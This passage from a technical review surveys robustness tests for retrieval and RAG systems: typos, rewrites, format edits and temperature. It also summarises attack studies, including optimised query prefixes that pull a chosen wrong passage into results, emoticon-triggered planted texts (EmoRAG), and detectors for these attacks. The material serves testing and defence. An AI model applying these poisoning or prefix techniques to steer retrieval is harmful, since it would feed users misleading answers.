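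*RAGStress* describes relevance poisoning in two ways. In the main text, filler replaces the document's content, while in the appendix, two or three off-topic sentences follow the correct answer. The scores fit only the appendix's description. Llama 3.1 8B gets 42.3% without documents, so it could hardly reach 94.0% with poisoned documents if the answer had been removed. The small drop in score therefore shows that these models can ignore a few off-topic sentences, but not how they respond when a document no longer contains the answer.

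Contradiction and factual corruption also differ in what the model must do to answer correctly. A contradictory document still contains the correct answer, followed by a statement that another option is right. Under factual corruption, only the wrong answer remains and the filter hides every true version, so the model can be right only by overruling the document from memory or by reasoning. *RAGStress* counts a model that follows the false document as wrong, but an entity replacement test would count it as correct, because in that test the model should answer only from the passages. Before using these scores, a tester has to decide whether the product should follow its documents or overrule them when they are false.

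Severity affected accuracy less than the type of damage did, and accuracy did not fall steadily as severity increased. For Sonnet 4, moderate contradictions lowered accuracy to 41.1%, while subtle and obvious ones left it at about 56%. Three other models showed the same pattern less clearly. The subtle versions hedge and the obvious ones make bold claims, so a plausible, moderately confident error may be the most convincing. No human readers checked the severity grades, so the pattern may also come from how the language model wrote the moderate versions.

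In the last row of the table, Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% even though about 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged. Half of the damaged versions contain only typos or off-topic sentences. If the retriever returned all types equally often, about 60% of the documents would still have supported the correct option without contradicting it. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a system can withstand a knowledge base that is 79% false.

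### Changes of format and style

SURE, the framework by Yang, Wu and colleagues, applies 13 edits that should leave the facts intact. In one of its examples, a model asked for the atomic number of indium correctly answered 49 when the retrieved text was in JSON, but 59 when the same text was in Markdown or YAML.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 Google queries, half of which Mistral 7B could answer without documents. They retrieved 100 documents for each query, edited them, and kept the edits that passed their checks. They counted how often the answer went from correct to wrong (a loss) or from wrong to correct (a win). The table shows the results, in percentages, for Mistral 7B on questions it could answer unaided, using documents that contain the answer.

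| Edit | Losses | Wins | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 7.33 | 7.67 | 73.02 | 73.37 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 5.44 | 5.22 | 69.91 | 69.69 |
| HTML | 9.30 | 3.67 | 70.81 | 65.18 |
| Markdown | 3.98 | 3.53 | 70.81 | 70.36 |

Simpler language barely changes average accuracy, although it changes whether the answer is correct for 15% of the items. HTML affects slightly fewer items, but most of those answers go from correct to incorrect, so accuracy drops by more than five points.

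The format edits are the stronger evidence because a fixed rule produces them, so they can't alter the facts by accident. A language model writes the simpler versions, and the checks may miss a lost detail, so some of that 15% could be the right response to a change in the document's content.

In SURE, documents that lack the answer make a model look more robust than it is, because an answer that is wrong both before and after the edit counts as robust. When Mistral 7B couldn't answer a question unaided and the document didn't help, correctness stayed the same about 99% of the time, but the model was almost always wrong both times. Testers should report these cases separately or leave them out.

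Yang and colleagues also collected hard cases in which the answers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had switched between right and wrong, and ran larger models on them. DeepSeek-V3's answers stayed right or stayed wrong in 94–97% of these cases, depending on the type of edit. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, was only 83–88%, so reasoning at length didn't help here. A tester would have to run both models several times on the unedited documents to find out how much of that gap is chance.

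### Adding query words to a document

Testers can also inject words to learn how a ranker works. If adding a query word to a document raises the document's score, the ranker may be counting matches. But the added word also makes the document longer, which can affect the score.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) use filler words to control for document length in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they make two versions of the document "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC", one ending with an extra "snowfall" and the other with a filler word such as "a". Both have the same number of tokens, so a difference in score comes from the added word. The expected result follows an old rule of retrieval research that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of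 a query word should score higher.

The rule describes how a word-matching ranker behaves, which isn't always what a user wants. A stray "snowfall" at the end of a document adds no information for the reader, and rewarding it encourages keyword stuffing. A rise in score shows that the ranker counts words, but whether that is a fault depends on how much the score rises.

The effect also depends on which word is added and where. For the query "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?", adding "the" to a document will probably change its score very little, but adding "Wellesley" may change it a lot. In an example with five queries, the score was higher when the word was near the start of the document. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ranker may have learned to give the opening more weight because its training data put titles first.

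They tested TAS-B, a small dense retriever, and used activation patching to find which parts of it respond to the extra word. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. The tester runs the model on the version with the query word and saves its activations, then runs it on the version with filler. In a third run, the model again reads the filler version, but the tester overwrites one activation with the saved value and lets the computation continue. If the score rises towards that of the query-word version, the overwritten part carries information about the extra word. The size of the effect is

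$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{query word}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

where $s$ is the ranking score in each run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference.

TAS-B has 72 attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Patching four of them together restored more than the whole difference. Two of these heads, in the early layers, link an added word to earlier copies of the same word, and the other two, in later layers, seem to combine this signal with the rest of the document. The four heads had a strong effect on the most relevant documents and almost none on the least relevant, so they appear to amplify relevance the model has already detected.

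Chen and colleagues located a mechanism, but their results don't show how often it matters, because they kept only the 100 of about 6,800 queries whose scores changed most after the edit. That selection is reasonable because patching needs a large score difference, but the average effect on ordinary queries must be smaller. When they replaced query words with filler instead of adding query words, no single attention head stood out.

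*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the method as a free Python package. The tester writes a function that edits a document, and the package pads the original to the same length, runs the model and patches its activations. The paper's example adds "MechIR!" to the start of every document. Position can change the effect, so a tester should also try the same edit at the end.

In a demonstration on 1,000 texts, Parry and colleagues found that the response to added query words was spread over many heads in a dense retriever, and none stood out. In a ranker that reads the query and document together, several heads responded consistently, mostly in the last layers. The dense retriever result fits poorly with the four heads in TAS-B, perhaps because Parry and colleagues did not choose texts for a large change in score.

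Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a ranker of this joint type. They added either "Quebec" or a related word, "Toronto", to "Quebec is a small city in Canada". The same four heads passed both signals to the final score almost equally strongly. Other parts of the model reduced the credit for repeated words and for long documents, much as BM25 does. Partial credit for related words is useful when a passage has "first performance" instead of "premiere", but not when someone searches for Quebec and the passage mentions Toronto. The model's sensitivity to length is also a good reason to use matched filler in such tests.

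### Finding the words a document lacks

Instead of choosing the word to add, a tester can search for words that would raise a document. In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen do this for documents outside the top *K*:

1. Take the top *K* documents for the query and *K* others, and represent each by how often it contains about 150 important words.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict from these counts whether a document is in the top *K*.
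3. Search for small changes to the counts that make the classifier move the document into the top *K*, and keep a solution that only adds words.
4. Add those words to the document and let the real ranker score it again.

The last step is essential, because with *K* = 10 the classifier learns from only 20 documents and can easily be wrong about the ranker.

Chandna and Sen tested six rankers on 500 query-document pairs from each of three collections. The added words improved the document's rank in about 70% of cases on average (an earlier version of the paper gave about 60%). The rate ranged from 46% for one older neural ranker to 82% for monoT5. Between about a third and more than half of the suggested words, depending on the ranker and the collection, were not in the query, so the method can find associations a tester might not think of.

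The paper compares its method with two baselines. Adding the query words that the document lacked worked in 34–63% of cases, and adding frequent words from the top five documents worked in 31–75%. The paper describes its own method as better throughout, but on one collection the top-document words tied with it for monoT5 and beat it by a point for another ranker, Splade. The reported figures for query words also need care, because this baseline is said to have added about ten words per passage for monoT5, although the queries averaged only 5.9 words.

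Success here means any rise in rank, even by one place, so the 70% doesn't show how many documents reached the top *K*. The method also added about 13 words to passages that averaged 65, and the comparison didn't include random words or matched filler. Random words can often raise a document's rank, as they did in the PRADA experiments, so a tester who uses this method should also test the same number of random words in the same place and report the difference.

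## Changing the query: added terms, prefixes, typos and rewrites

Editing one document mostly affects that document's score, while editing the query can change every document's score. The expected result depends on whether the edit changes what the user is asking. Misspelling "magic flute premiere" as "magic flut premiere" doesn't change the request, but adding "costumes" does.

### Adding a document's words to the query

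CREDENCE, the tool that removes sentences until a document drops in the ranking, can also explain a ranking by changing the query. Rorseth and colleagues add words from a chosen document to the query until the document reaches a rank set by the user:

1. List the words in the document that the query doesn't already contain.
2. Score each word by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in the others.
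3. Try single words first, from the highest score down, then pairs with the highest total score, then larger sets.
4. Run the ranker on each new query and record the queries that bring the document to the chosen rank. Stop after finding as many as the user requested.

A common version of the TF-IDF formula is

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ appears in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of documents that contain $t$. CREDENCE compares the document only with the others in the ranked list. In the five-passage list for *The Magic Flute*, "Schikaneder" appears once in C and nowhere else, so it scores log(5/1) ≈ 1.61. The year 1791 appears in both A and C and scores only log(5/2) ≈ 0.92. The search for queries that favour C would therefore try "Schikaneder"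 before "1791".

In the "covid outbreak" example, the fake news article about microchips in vaccines ranked third. The user asked for seven queries that would bring it to second place or higher. Adding "5G" to the original query raised the article to second, and adding both "5G" and "microchip" raised it to first. Neither term appeared in the other nine documents.

Rorseth and colleagues write that trying small additions first guarantees minimal explanations. This is true of the first query found but not of all seven. "Covid outbreak 5G" already reaches second place, so the longer query contains an unnecessary word. A tester who wants only minimal results can skip every set of added terms that contains an earlier successful set.

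The example also doesn't show a fault in the ranker. Someone who adds "5G" to a search about the outbreak is probably asking about the conspiracy theory, and an article about that theory is more relevant to the new query than to the old one. An assessor would have to judge the documents again for the new query before calling the new ranking wrong. The method is more useful for finding which searches lead people to a particular document, for example when a health agency wants to know who is likely to see a false article. For that purpose, the tester should repeat the whole search with each new query, because other articles about 5G may enter the results.

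### Optimised prefixes

A prefix can change which passages a dense retriever returns even if the prefix means nothing to a reader, because the extra tokens move the query's embedding and may bring it closer to a different passage. Hu and colleagues measured how often their optimised prefixes brought a chosen wrong passage into the results.

They used questions about film professionals, basketball players, books and Nobel Prize winners, with 1,000 entries in each dataset. Prefixes were 5 tokens long for three general language models used as retrievers, and 10 tokens long for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a model made for text embeddings. They tested only questions for which the retriever had found the correct passage without a prefix. The table shows how often the chosen wrong passage entered the top ten:

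| Embedding model | Prefix | Film | Basketball | Books | Nobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 5 tokens | 88.6% | 59.6% | 63.8% | 77.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 tokens | 41.6% | 29.6% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 5 tokens | 45.7% | 52.6% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 10 tokens | 22.5% | 28.9% | 19.8% | 71.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to a working system because the three general models were weak retrievers even without an attack. GPT-J-6B, for example, found the correct passage in its top ten for only 51.5% of the film questions, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral found it for all of them. The embedding model was also the hardest to mislead on three of the four datasets, despite the longer prefix, but its 71.6% on the Nobel questions shows that this resistance is unreliable.

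These figures measure which passages the system retrieves, not how often it answers wrongly. If the wrong passage enters the top ten, the generator may still ignore it or answer from what it learned in training.

Most prefixes don't have this effect. Hu and colleagues adapted two other search methods, both designed to bypass language models' safety training, and tested them with Mistral-7B. Neither brought the wrong passage into the top ten more than 7.3% of the time on any dataset. An unoptimised prefix should do so even less often.

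Hu and colleagues also propose two ways to detect the attack from a model's internal activity. SATe examines attention throughout the network. ACT applies a simple classifier to the activations in the last layer and needs less than a tenth as many parameters as SATe. For each dataset, they used 100 queries with attack prefixes and 100 with harmless ones, and kept 40% for testing. The AUROC was 91–100% for SATe and 86–100% for ACT, where guessing gives 50%.

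These scores may not carry over to real traffic. The harmless prefixes consisted of key words from the correct passage, so the detectors never had to distinguish attacks from ordinary openings such as "Hi, quick question". Attacks also made up half of the test but would be rare in practice. If one query in 1,000 were an attack and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every attack.

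### What the emoticon result means

In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether emoticons such as "(@_@)" can control retrieval. They added five texts containing an emoticon to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. When the query began with a single copy of the same emoticon, the dense retriever Contriever returned almost exactly those five texts (F1 above 0.92 on all three datasets), but it returned none of them when the query had no emoticon.

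A user who types an emoticon is at risk only if someone has planted texts with the same one. When the emoticons in the query and the texts differed, the F1 was close to zero. The paper calls the effect a "single-emoticon disaster", but the success rates near 100% in its main experiment come from a stronger setting, with four copies of the emoticon at both ends of the query and of each planted text.

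The result still reveals a weakness in dense retrievers, which are supposed to match meaning. A rare string that appears in both the query and a document can outweigh the rest of the query. Zhou and colleagues also report that emoticons lowered nDCG on four standard retrieval datasets, which is closer to what an ordinary user might experience.

Their claim that larger models are more vulnerable has less support. Retrievers with more than 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 1.00, but the smaller ones already had 0.96 to 0.99, so F1 could show little difference between them. Having a language model paraphrase the query removed the emoticon and its effect, but required extra model calls and searches.

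### Greetings, politeness and informal language

The prefixes real users type are mostly greetings and polite phrases. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) measured how such language affects two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed. For each of four question datasets, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite 5,000 queries to be more polite, less formal or harder to read. They also made versions with typos and versions translated into Afrikaans and back.

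Polite rewrites, such as those beginning "Would you be so kind as to share", lowered recall at 5 by 6.48% on average. Informal ones, such as "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?", lowered it more. In the worst case, on queries from the Bing search engine, Contriever's recall fell by 40.41%, from 0.25 to about 0.15. ModernBERT's recall on the same dataset fell by 15.55%, from 0.40 to about 0.34.

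These results don't isolate the effect of "Hey", because the model rewrote the whole query. The informal rewrites also added almost 14 tokens on average, while the polite ones added about 7. A tester could measure the effect of the greeting alone by putting it in front of every query and leaving the other words unchanged. A neutral prefix of the same length can serve as the control, as filler words do in tests on documents.

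Translating queries into Afrikaans and back lowered recall by 19.56% on average, but some of that drop comes from damaged names. In one published example, a question about the ship HMS Blankney came back as a question about "HMS Blankey", so a retriever that fails on the new query does so because of the misspelled name rather than the paraphrasing.

Cao and colleagues also ran nine open language models with and without retrieval. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the rewrites lowered the RAG systems' scores by 22.53% on average, compared with 10.78% for the models alone. They conclude that errors build up across the pipeline. That is plausible, but a larger relative drop doesn't mean the RAG systems scored lower than the models alone.

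The size of the drop also depends on the score used. Across all the experiments, exact match fell by 41.15%, while the share of answers containing the correct string fell by only 16.52%. Much of the loss in exact match must therefore come from extra wording around a correct answer, perhaps because informal questions get more conversational replies.

### Typos and paraphrases in earlier retrieval research

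Researchers were testing retrieval systems with typos and paraphrases before RAG became common. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) started with an existing dataset in which crowdworkers had written an average of 57.7 different queries for each information need described to them. Penha and colleagues compared pairs of these queries and found that 43% of the changes between them altered the meaning, for example by making the query more specific.

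They then generated four kinds of edits meant to keep the meaning: misspellings, paraphrases, changes in word order, and changes from natural language to keywords. These edits lowered the scores of seven ranking systems by about 20% on average. Misspellings had the largest effect, lowering nDCG@10 by 0.25 on one dataset, while changes in word order lowered it by less than 0.01. A misspelling lowers scores most when it changes the query's only distinctive word. Changing "theraderm" to "thrraderm" in "what is theraderm used for" lowered a neural ranker's score from 1 to 0.

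The check on the edits is at least as useful as the scores. Penha and colleagues inspected the generated queries by hand and recorded how many were valid:

| Edit | Valid on TREC-DL-2019 | Valid on ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 100% | 99.5% |
| Swap words | 100% | 100% |
| Translate into another language and back | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Synonym from word vectors | 62.8% | 62.0% |
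| Synonym from a thesaurus | 37.2% | 35.5% |

Translation, for example, turned "durable medical equipment" into "sustainable medical equipment". Language models write better paraphrases today, but an automatic thesaurus is still likely to change the meaning of many queries.

*Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (Campos, Zhai and Magnani, 2023) reports similar problems. One synonym edit changed "capital punishment" to "majuscule punishment", because a capital can be an upper-case letter. In tests of BERT-based dense retrievers, typos cut retrieval accuracy on the Bing queries from 71% to 41%. The paper explains that these models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so one wrong letter can turn a familiar word into several unfamiliar fragments. Typos reduced accuracy much less on long trivia questions than on short web queries. Retrieving 200 passages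 instead of 20 roughly halved the loss, which helps if a ranker then sorts the longer list.

In *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, Hagen, Scells and Potthast repeated Penha and colleagues' work and extended it to newer models, including E5-Mistral, with mixed results.

### Testing the retriever, the generator and the whole pipeline

Perçin and colleagues give the clearest account of where changing a query causes errors. They made five versions of every query for each type of edit (typos, formal tone, redundancy and ambiguity). They combined four retrievers with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters into 12 pipelines. The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset.

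They first tested the retrievers alone. The table shows recall at 5, in percent, for the dense retriever BGE and for BM25:

| Dataset | Retriever | Original | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
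| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

A formal tone did the least harm, and typos in a quarter of the words usually did the most. Redundancy hurt BM25 much more than BGE. The redundant version of a question about the dates of the Cannes Film Festival mentions filmmakers, actors and "the picturesque city of Cannes", and BM25 gives higher scores to passages that contain any of these words.

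Perçin and colleagues also conclude that sparse retrievers are more robust to typos. The table only partly supports this. BM25 lost fewer points than BGE on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but it started from a lower score. As a share of the original score, it lost more than BGE on Natural Questions and BioASQ. With typos in 10% of the words, for example, BM25 lost 28% of its recall on Natural Questions and BGE lost 23%.

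They then tested the generators alone, once without passages and once with only gold passages. Typos greatly lowered scores when the models had to answer from memory, but with gold passages the scores mostly recovered, especially at the 10% level. This may be because the passages supply the correct spelling. Ambiguity lowered scores in both settings. Redundancy had little effect on general questions but caused large drops on biomedical ones.

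In some cases, adding redundant text to the query raised Llama's score when it answered without retrieved passages. The instructions for writing these queries asked for "related redundant knowledge" that didn't directly answer the question, so some of the added text may have worked as a hint.

Scores without passages also didn't predict scores with them. Mistral was the best model with gold passages, but its results without passages varied between datasets. A tester who wants to know how a generator will behave in a RAG system should therefore test it with passages.

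In the whole pipeline, the scores mostly rose and fell with the retriever's recall. Perçin and colleagues conclude that the retriever largely determines the end result, and the pattern was clearest on Natural Questions. To check it question by question, they measured how strongly a change in each component's score correlated with a change in the pipeline's score. These are the correlations for BGE with Llama 3.1 8B:

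| Dataset | Component tested alone | Formal | Redundant | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Retriever | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions | Generator with gold passages | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ | Retriever | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BioASQ | Generator with gold passages | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

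The retriever matters more than the generator for every edit on Natural Questions, but only for typos on BioASQ, where the generator matters more for the other three edits. A better retriever might therefore do little for a medical system whose users write wordy questions. Even the highest correlation, 0.40, accounts for only 16% of the variation between questions, so the retriever's average recall poorly predicts which individual answers will change.

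### Systems that decide when to search

In an adaptive RAG system, the model decides whether to search, so rewording a query can affect that decision as well as the results. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, April 2026) tested two such systems. DRAGIN searches when the model's next-token probabilities suggest that it is uncertain. In Search-o1, the model writes its own search queries while it reasons.

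Jang and colleagues took questions from six datasets and used a language model and other software to produce six variations of each. Twelve volunteers also wrote 1,200 rewrites, two for each of 600 questions. For up to 55% of questions, human rephrasing changed whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model decided to search.

That figure includes every question for which at least one of the two rewrites changed the decision. If each rewrite independently had a 33% chance of changing the decision, about 55% of questions would be included, so the rate for a single rewrite is probably well below 55%. Random variation in the model's output doesn't explain the result. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the rate was still 44.6% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

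The next table shows how often Search-o1's answer contained the correct one, in percent, with the model QwQ-32B:

| Dataset | Original | Human rewrites | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 38.2 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 41.2 | 59.6 |
| TriviaQA | 77.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MuSiQue | 33.8 | 27.0 | 24.0 |

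Human rewrites scored 4.7 to 12.3 points lower than the originals. The row for Natural Questions is unreliable, because the original score had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs and spelling errors seem to have raised the score. Human rewrites existed for only 100 of the 500 questions in each dataset, so the first two columns may not cover the same questions. However, when Jang and colleagues compared only the questions with rewrites, the human versions again scored lower on most datasets.

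Jang and colleagues overstate when they call the rewrites semantically identical to the originals, because they let volunteers drop, add or simplify information as long as the same answer still fitted. The volunteers also saw the correct answer before writing, and all of them were researchers in language processing or a related field, so their queries may differ from what the public would type. The spelling condition was also harsh. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer", which is far worse than an ordinary typo.

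When a question needs several searches, small early differences can grow in later searches. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The first two searches were almost the same for the original question and the human rewrite. By the fourth, the model given the rewrite was looking for the director of a "korean movie", although the film, *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, is Ethiopian. Across the human rewrites, searches that drifted further from the originals also missed the gold documents more often, with a correlation of −0.35. Jang and colleagues describe this as a causal chain, but some rewrites may simply have been harder to answer.

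The number of searches per question also changed. For Search-o1 with QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, it differed from the number for the original query by 78–88% on average, depending on the edit. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7.

### Finding the component that failed

When a changed query produces a wrong answer, the tester can find the cause by first holding the documents fixed and then letting retrieval run again. In an ordinary pipeline, this takes four runs:

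| Run | Query used for the search | Query in the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | Reference run |
| 2 | Original | Changed | The generator's reaction to the new wording |
| 3 | Changed | Original | The effect of the new passages |
| 4 | Changed | Changed | What a user would experience |

For run 2, the tester saves the passages from run 1 and puts them in the prompt in the same order. Suppose the system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in run 1, 78 in run 2, 66 in run 3 and 62 in run 4. Changing only the wording lowers the number of correct answers by 2, changing only the passages lowers it by 14, and changing both lowers it by 18, which is 2 more than the separate drops combined. A better retriever or a spelling corrector before the search would help this system much more than a different generator.

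If the saved passages lack the evidence for some questions, run 2 partly measures the generator's memory. Repeating it with gold passages, as Perçin and colleagues did, shows whether the generator can still use good evidence when the question is badly worded. If the pipeline has a separate ranker, the tester should also save the retriever's candidates and rerank them for the changed query. If a relevant candidate drops out of the top *k*, the ranker is the likely cause.

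In an adaptive system, the model may start a new search in run 2, so the tester also has to switch searching off and supply all the passages from the reference run. If the answer is still correct, the tester can switch searching back on and compare the two sequences of searches step by step. The first search that differs in meaning, or that one run skips, is the place to look for the fault. Two runs of the original query may also diverge, so the tester should compare those first.

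## Running the test and scoring the change

A generator can give different answers to the same prompt. If the system answers 1791 in the reference run and 1787 after an edit, the edit may have caused the change, or the model may sometimes answer 1787 without the edit. To tell which, the tester has to run the unchanged input more than once.

### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls this step:

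$$p(v_k)=\frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

where $l_k$ is the logit of token $v_k$. A low temperature sharpens the distribution, so the likeliest token wins more often, and a high temperature flattens it. Zhou and colleagues give the correct formula in *TempPerturb-Eval*, but their description of it reverses the two.

Suppose the model has written "It premiered in" and three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 1:

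| Token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 4 | 98% | 84% | 63% |
| 1787 | 2 | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| 1975 | 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token instead. Even then, a commercial service may return different answers to the same prompt, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher.

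Some newer models don't let the tester set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on that model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message about a model that accepts only the default value of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception when its reasoning effort is "none". When the temperature is fixed, the tester can still measure the randomness by repeating runs.

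A few repeats can miss much variation. If a model answers 1791 nine times in ten and 1787 otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time.

### Perturbations at eleven temperatures

Zhou and colleagues tested how perturbations and temperature interact, using 600 questions from HotpotQA. The questions were of two types, bridge and comparison, with 100 for each combination of type and number of supporting sentences (two, three or four). A bridge question requires the model to identify a linking entity first, such as the composer of an opera, and then a fact about it. A comparison question asks about two entities of the same kind.

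| Part of the design | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | Supporting sentences unchanged, partly replaced, partly removed, or with entities masked |
| Model | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, deepseek-reasoner |
| Temperature | 0.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Question type | Bridge, comparison |
| Runs | Three per question in every condition |

Four inputs, five models, eleven temperatures and two question types make 440 conditions. With three runs per question, the full design requires 396,000 answers. The edits changed one sentence if a question had two or three supporting sentences, and two if it had four, so they altered a third of the evidence for questions with three supporting sentences and half for the others.

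They scored the answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to match each token in the answer with the most similar token in a reference text. HotpotQA's correct answers are often just a word or a phrase, so GPT-4o combined each question and its correct answer into a full sentence to serve as the reference.

| Models | Score at lower temperatures | Effect of raising the temperature |
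|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o | 0.95–0.97 | Sharp fall from 1.4; below the Llama models at 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92–0.93 | Gradual fall from 0.6 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 0.90 | Almost none |

Every perturbation lowered GPT-4o's score more as the temperature rose. At a temperature of 2.0, replacing or removing sentences lowered the score substantially, while masking entities lowered it much less. Temperature had nearly the same effect on bridge and comparison questions. In most models, perturbations made the scores vary more on comparison questions than on bridge questions.

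Zhou and colleagues also read the GPT-4o and deepseek-reasoner answers whose scores dropped most. Replacing or removing sentences often led to refusals, such as "The retrieved document does not provide...", while masking entities led to incomplete or wrong answers. GPT-4o tended to write fluent but incorrect answers, whereas deepseek-reasoner's were short and incomplete.

### How far to trust these results

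DeepSeek's documentation states that setting a temperature for deepseek-reasoner causes no error but has no effect, so this model's result can't show how temperature affects the score. All eleven temperatures were the same setting, and a steady score is expected. The paper also reports that the model became sensitive to perturbations from a temperature of 0.2, which must be due to chance or some other difference between the runs. Its advice to use deepseek-reasoner where temperatures vary is therefore unsupported.

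Long reasoning may also have cut some of this model's answers short, because Zhou and colleagues limited output to 1,000 tokens and DeepSeek counts the model's reasoning towards that limit.

For the other models, Zhou and colleagues conclude that temperature affects correctness more than the type of perturbation does. This conclusion depends on the ranges they chose. They raised the temperature to 2.0, where GPT-4o's answers often contained code fragments and mixed languages, but tested each perturbation at only one strength. A stronger perturbation, such as removing all the supporting sentences, might have reversed the comparison. At temperatures up to 0.6, they found the models relatively robust to the perturbations.

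BERTScore makes the size of these effects hard to judge. GPT-4o's answers at 2.0 still often scored between 0.70 and 0.80, so good answers and near-nonsense differ by only about 0.2. A wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence would barely lower the score. A refusal also scores poorly, even though it may be the right response when the evidence has been removed.

The reference sentences may favour the GPT models, because GPT-4o wrote them and was also one of the models tested. A correct one-word answer would lose points for not being a sentence, which could explain part of deepseek-reasoner's lower score. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 references by hand and found no invented content, but a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

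The experiment tests only the generator, because every prompt began with the gold sentences and no retriever was involved. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested, so the experiment's recommended temperature limits shouldn't guide the settings of a current system. The design is still worth copying, especially the repeated runs on unchanged input.

### Choosing how to score a change

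A tester can compare the new output with the correct answer to measure damage, or with the reference run to measure change. If an answer changes from one wrong year to another, only the second comparison detects it.

| Measure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Names, dates and numbers | Treats "1791" and "It premiered in 1791" as different |
| Contains the correct answer | Longer factual answers | Accepts "It premiered in 1787, not 1791" |
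| Edit distance | Finding small changes in wording | Gives a wrong year a smaller distance than a correct paraphrase |
| Embedding similarity | Long answers with free wording | Hardly reacts to a negation or a changed number |
| LLM judge | Long answers where the meaning matters | Costs an extra call, and its verdict may vary between runs |
| Rank shift | Search results | Gives equal weight to moves that users never see |
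| Flip rate | Outputs that are clearly the same or different | Includes changes that would have happened without the edit |

When a ranking feeds a generator, the tester should also report whether the document crossed the top-*k* cut-off, because a move that does not cross it leaves the same passages in the prompt.

Jang and colleagues, who tested systems that decide when to search, also measured how much the answers to different versions of a question varied:

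$$\text{Div}_i=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{v<w}\big(1-\cos(e_{i,v},e_{i,w})\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of versions of question $i$, and $e_{i,v}$ is the embedding of the answer to version $v$. The formula averages the distance between every pair of answers, so you can compute it without knowing the correct answer. Like other measures of consistency, it can't detect when a system gives the same wrong answer to every version.

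Similarity scores also need a baseline, so a tester should first run the same unedited query more than once and measure how similar the answers are. For Search-o1 with QwQ-32B on SQuAD, answers to edited queries had an average similarity of only 0.55–0.59 to the answers to the original queries. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of that difference came from the edits, because the answers to two identical queries might also differ a good deal in wording.

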